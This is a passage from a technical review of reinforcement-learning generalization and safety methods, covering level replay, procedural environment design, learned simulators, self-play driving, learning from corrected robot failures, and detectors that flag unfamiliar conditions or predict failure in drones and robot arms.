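1. Choose between a new level and one the agent has already played. Replay becomes more common as the supply of new levels runs out.
2. Play the level, and compare the critic's predictions of future reward with estimates based on what happened next.
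3. Score the level by the average size of the prediction error.
4. Rank the levels by score and favour the highest when choosing one to replay.
5. Reserve some replays (a tenth on Procgen) for levels that the agent hasn't played recently, because their scores may be out of date.

Prediction error is a rough measure of how much the agent still has to learn. If a drone always crosses one room with a return of −20 and always crashes in another with a return of −100, the critic learns to predict both returns, and both rooms get low scores. If the drone crosses a third room half the time, the critic may predict −60 and be wrong by 40 on every flight, so that room gets a high score. However, unpredictable gusts could also keep the error high in a room where the drone has nothing left to learn.

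Garcin and colleagues offer another explanation of why this helps. To predict the return perfectly on every training level, the critic may have to recognize each level, and the policy usually shares part of its network with the critic. A very low error can therefore be a sign of memorization. They use an existing bound on the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, D is the range of possible returns, and I measures how much the policy reveals about which level it is playing. If I stayed the same, quadrupling n would halve the bound. In Procgen experiments, choosing levels to minimize I directly gave the smallest gap, but the agents learned too little for it to be worthwhile. Prioritizing levels with a high prediction error gave a better balance between learning and a small gap.

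Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They also combined replay with UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the agent sees. The table shows average scores on unseen levels for five of the 16 games, and the average over all 16 relative to uniform sampling.

| Game | Uniform sampling | Replay | UCB-DrAC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
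| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| All games, relative score | 100% | 128% | 130% | 176% |

The combination's average gain of 76 percent was a record in 2021, but about two-thirds of it came from two games, BigFish and Dodgeball. The median gain across games was about 21 percent, compared with about 9 percent for replay alone. Replay did not improve results on Maze, where ExpGen's exploring policy later scored 8.2.

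Replay helped more in some MiniGrid mazes. In one set with obstructed paths, agents that replayed levels from a pool of 6,000 did better on unseen mazes than agents that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion. The method moved to harder mazes as training went on, without difficulty labels. But it took around 4,000 updates to find a useful order, and the experiment had only three training runs.

### Creating new levels

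Replay can't add situations that the training set lacks. Automatic environment design also generates levels, usually searching for those with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. One such method, ACCEL, starts with random levels and keeps those with high estimated regret. The agent trains only on the levels ACCEL keeps. ACCEL then makes small changes to these levels, tests the results, and keeps any that also have high estimated regret. In Jiang's experiments, this turned simple mazes and terrain into complex ones as the agent improved.

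A generator can also create levels that teach the wrong skill. Garcin and colleagues built mazes in which green moss tended to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it. The agent saw only the adjacent squares, so its best strategy was to search mossy areas first. Generators that didn't account for this pattern produced many mazes without it. Agents trained with these generators often did well on such mazes but poorly on the intended ones. Their generalization gap was small because they did badly on both the original training mazes and the test mazes.

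The researchers' own method, SSED, learns from 512 example mazes to generate similar ones. Its return on unseen mazes of the intended kind was 1.25 times that of the next best method. On mazes nine times larger, it succeeded more than twice as often as the next best. But if the example mazes had lacked something that mattered later, such as moving obstacles, the generated mazes would probably have lacked it too.

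### Practising in a learned simulator

When no simulator exists, a neural network can learn to imitate the environment from recordings. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on a million recorded steps from each of seven Procgen games. Given recent images and an action, it generates the next image, while other networks predict the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent trains only on these generated episodes. The method replays the starting points and episode lengths from which the agent has the most left to learn.

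On unseen levels of the real games, the agents scored 17 to 47 percent higher than the best method that learned directly from the recordings. (The paper reports a 35 percent gain on Maze, but its scores of 5.41 and 4.32 give 25 percent.) Almost all of the gain came from the replay, since agents trained in the learned simulator with randomly chosen starting points and lengths stayed within 7 percent of the best direct method on every game.

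The scores were still low. In CoinRun, the agents averaged 6.2, while PPO scored 8.6 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where it could play the real game. In Heist, the agents averaged 2.9, slightly below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play, so the 38 percent gain there may not reflect any useful skill. Each agent took about four days to train on one graphics card, after 10 hours of training for the learned simulator.

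### Self-play driving

The strongest evidence for scale and variety comes from simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. In self-play, the other vehicles use copies of the same policy, so traffic becomes more capable as the policy improves. The training also varied the type of road user, the turning radius and how closely drivers follow traffic laws.

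The policy never trained on human driving, but it set records on three independent benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset), where the previous best systems had been trained specifically for each one. The tests included recorded scenes with human drivers. Good performance by one policy in several settings it had not practised in is much stronger evidence of generalization than a good score on new levels from a single generator.

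Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) puts the distance between collisions or departures from the road at more than 3 million kilometres. These figures imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres per hour.

Human drivers in the United States average about 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). The policy's simulated figure is nearly four times as high, but this doesn't show that it is nearly four times as safe as a person, because the simulated vehicles drove among copies of themselves and the simulator could include only the hazards its designers had represented. The human figure also depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as a crash. The same paper gives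 a rate as high as one per 24,800 kilometres for San Francisco.

Self-play also leaves a policy unprepared for drivers who behave differently from its copies. KataGo's weakness against an unusual opponent illustrates the risk, although that opponent was trying to cause a failure and other drivers rarely do. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably around people and be unable to coordinate with them safely. It proposes rewarding behaviour to which a model trained on human driving assigns a high probability.

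It is also unclear how varied the training was. *TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow's maps as entirely synthetic and its vehicles as having homogeneous dynamics. Homogeneous dynamics are hard to reconcile with the varied turning radius, unless the term refers to other aspects of how the vehicles move.

Fast simulation makes this much practice feasible. Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. If the cars average 20 kilometres per hour, it would cover 1.6 billion kilometres in about nine days. Training on camera images takes much more computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning directly from images needs too many samples at the scale of a full driving model. The paper instead uses a more efficient form of self-play and adapts the resulting policy to real images.

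Others have not yet matched Gigaflow's performance. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* used a similar approach with a different simulator, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but its policies performed worse. The project also made major changes to the training, so this is weak evidence against Gigaflow's result, but it suggests that self-play alone isn't enough to reproduce it.

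### Learning from corrected failures

A policy's own mistakes can be useful training data. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. π0.5 had learned by imitation, so the results don't directly show how well the method would work with reinforcement learning.

The researchers ran the model until they had a collection of failures, then used a motion planner to produce corrected versions. They trained one part of the network to generate successful actions and another to generate failed ones. When the robot acts, the method steers its movements away from the predicted failure. The strength of this push depends on how much the two predictions differ:

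strength = α × (1 − cosine similarity)

While the robot is still reaching for an object, successful and failed attempts look much the same, so the push is close to zero. If its grip starts to slip, the predictions diverge and the push grows.

The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects or cluttered scenes, with 75 trials per result.

| Task | Successful demonstrations only | With corrected failures | With corrections and steering |
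|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the corrected demonstrations. They also enlarged the training set, so part of the gain may be due to the extra data. Adding the same number of ordinary demonstrations instead would test this. Steering added 19 successes over 225 trials, a smaller and less certain gain.

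A test on a real robot arm provided better evidence for steering. The same trained model picked up a yellow cube in 25 of 50 trials without steering and 46 of 50 with it. But the model had trained on this task, so the test didn't show whether steering helps with a new object. The training data also included 50 real failures. Failing to pick up a cube does little harm, but 50 drone crashes could be expensive and dangerous.

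### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A detector checks whether current conditions resemble those in training, without changing the policy. It can monitor observations, dynamics or both. For example, an overloaded drone's readings might all be familiar, but the drone would climb more slowly than usual for its thrust.

Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

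Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, used only two features of each sensor's last 10 readings. One is their mean, which changes if, say, a drone flies lower than usual. The other measures how closely the latest reading matches the earlier ones:

similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the previous nine, and s and σ are constants. A standard anomaly detector then scores how unusual the two features are, and DEEDEE averages the scores over all the sensors.

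DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, PEDM in 4 minutes, and an older detector with 794 features in 20 minutes. DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.96 for noise that persisted over time and between 0.65 and 0.85 for other changes to the robot or its actions. PEDM learns to predict the next state and flags large errors. The table compares DEEDEE and PEDM on severe changes to a simulated arm that reaches for a target.

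| Severe change | DEEDEE | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Random noise added to actions | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Constant offset added to actions | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Body mass changed | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Outside force applied | 0.65 | 0.98 |

DEEDEE did better than PEDM in most of the 12 tests with noisy observations. According to the paper's text it won all 12, but the results show PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM did much better on four of the five severe changes above. To choose between them, a designer would need to know which kind of change to expect, and that is often unclear in advance.

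*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* also trains a detector on what normally happens next. Five networks reconstruct each new state given the previous one, and the detector raises an alarm if all five errors exceed a threshold. In four simulated tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 overall and from 0.70 to 0.86 when only physical parameters such as gravity changed. The changes were random and could be very small, so some of the missed cases may have been almost identical to training conditions.

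The detector is guaranteed to catch at least a fraction 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions, but it would raise many false alarms. As the paper describes the procedure, δ = 0.05 sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of errors on familiar transitions, so one network would flag about 95 percent of familiar transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree would lower this to about 77 percent if their errors were independent. The guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones do, which data from familiar conditions can't establish.

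Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would raise unnecessary alarms. The lightest noise in the DEEDEE experiments reduced the policy's reward by only 1 percent, yet detecting it counted as a success. Stopping a drone over such a small loss would usually be a mistake.

### Predicting failure

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failure itself. Their method, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action also seems uncertain.

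FIPER checks observations with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. It does so less accurately when an observation is unlike those runs. FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences from the policy. Widely scattered sequences are more likely to mean that the policy is uncertain than sequences that fall into two clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, which may both be good options. FIPER adds up each measure over recent steps, so one odd camera image is less likely to set off an alarm.

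The researchers tested policies trained by imitation on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair. They introduced changes such as different block sizes and starting positions. FIPER needed only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, with no examples of failure. The table shows how the results depended on the rule for raising an alarm.

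| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum episode length |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The sensitive threshold with both signals gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Its accuracy averaged 78 percent when successes and failures counted equally, and ranged from 66 percent for sorting blocks to 96 percent for pushing a chair. The paper proves a limit on false alarms, but only for successful runs under familiar conditions and not for this threshold.

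If failures are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of every 100 runs. With a 91 percent detection rate and a 35 percent false alarm rate, FIPER would catch between 4 and 5 of the failures and flag about 33 of the 95 successful runs. Only about one alarm in eight would be real. Even if stopping always prevented the failure, stopping after every alarm would be worthwhile only if a failure were at least eight times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

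The alarm times also don't show how much warning the robot gets. They are measured from the start of the episode, so an alarm 30 percent of the way through is useless if the rope has already fallen off the table. A better measure would be the time between the alarm and the last moment when another action could still prevent the failure.

A moving machine needs enough warning to use its fallback. Suppose a drone flies at 4 metres per second, takes a reading every tenth of a second, and needs 10 unusual readings to raise an alarm. It travels 4 metres before it reacts. If it then needs 3 metres to stop, it will hit an obstacle that was 6 metres away when the unusual readings began. The fallback also has to work in the new conditions. Hovering is a poor choice if a rotor is failing, and so are the backup policies described earlier if their model of the dynamics is wrong.

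### Adding several constraints

These studies provide almost no evidence about how well the remedies work with several separate limits. Glossop's review came closest. It tested a version of PPO with a safety layer, which corrects each action to keep the pole's angle and the cart's position within their limits. This controller did poorly even without disturbances. Glossop explains that the layer could handle only one limit at a time, so it could break one while correcting for the other. The review then dropped this controller, so it didn't test limits and disturbances together.

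Domain randomization could hide a conflict between limits by averaging over contexts. Suppose the drone from the theory section trains half the time in light wind, where it can meet its limits on both close and high steps, and half in strong wind, where it can't meet both. Taking the corridor one time in three gives an average of 4 close steps and 6.7 high ones across both winds, so the policy would appear to meet both limits during training. But in strong wind alone, it averages 4.7 close steps, above the limit of 4.

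Level replay has a different weakness, because its usual score measures only errors in predicted reward and can miss unsafe behaviour. If a drone reliably reaches its marker in a room by flying too close to people, that room could get a low score and rarely be replayed. Adding errors in predicted safety costs to the score might help, but the replay studies above didn't test this.

Adding a detector for each limit would increase false alarms. Six independent detectors that each flag 5 percent of safe flights would together flag about 26 percent of them. The fallback would also have to keep the drone within all the limits at once. For example, if the drone climbs to get away from people, it may stay too high for too long.
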